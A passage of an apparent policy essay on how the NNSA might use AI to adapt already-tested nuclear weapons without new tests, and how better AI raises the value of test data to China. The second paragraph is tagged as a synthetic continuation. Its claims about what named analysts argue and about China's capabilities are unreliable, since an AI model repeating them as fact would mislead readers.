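NNSA could avoid much of this pressure by keeping its designers and their software close to weapons the country has already tested. The search would find fewer surprising designs, but the laboratories could certify the results with more confidence. This approach would be hard to combine with the tailored new weapons Williams wants, unless most of the changes were outside the nuclear explosive. Paine and McKinzie pointed out in 1998 that the United States could give existing explosives new casings, electronics and delivery systems to suit new missions. AI would be useful for this engineering, as Aires Tide suggests, and none of it needs a nuclear test.

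If Long is right that China has the computers and lacks mainly the data, better AI also makes each new test more valuable to China, because its designers could learn more from the results. American test data becomes more worth stealing for the same reason. American officials have often defended the test ban as a way to preserve their country's lead, which consists largely of records that nobody else has. A stolen model might let China avoid the political damage of testing again, but the United States would lose part of the advantage that makes the moratorium attractive to it.
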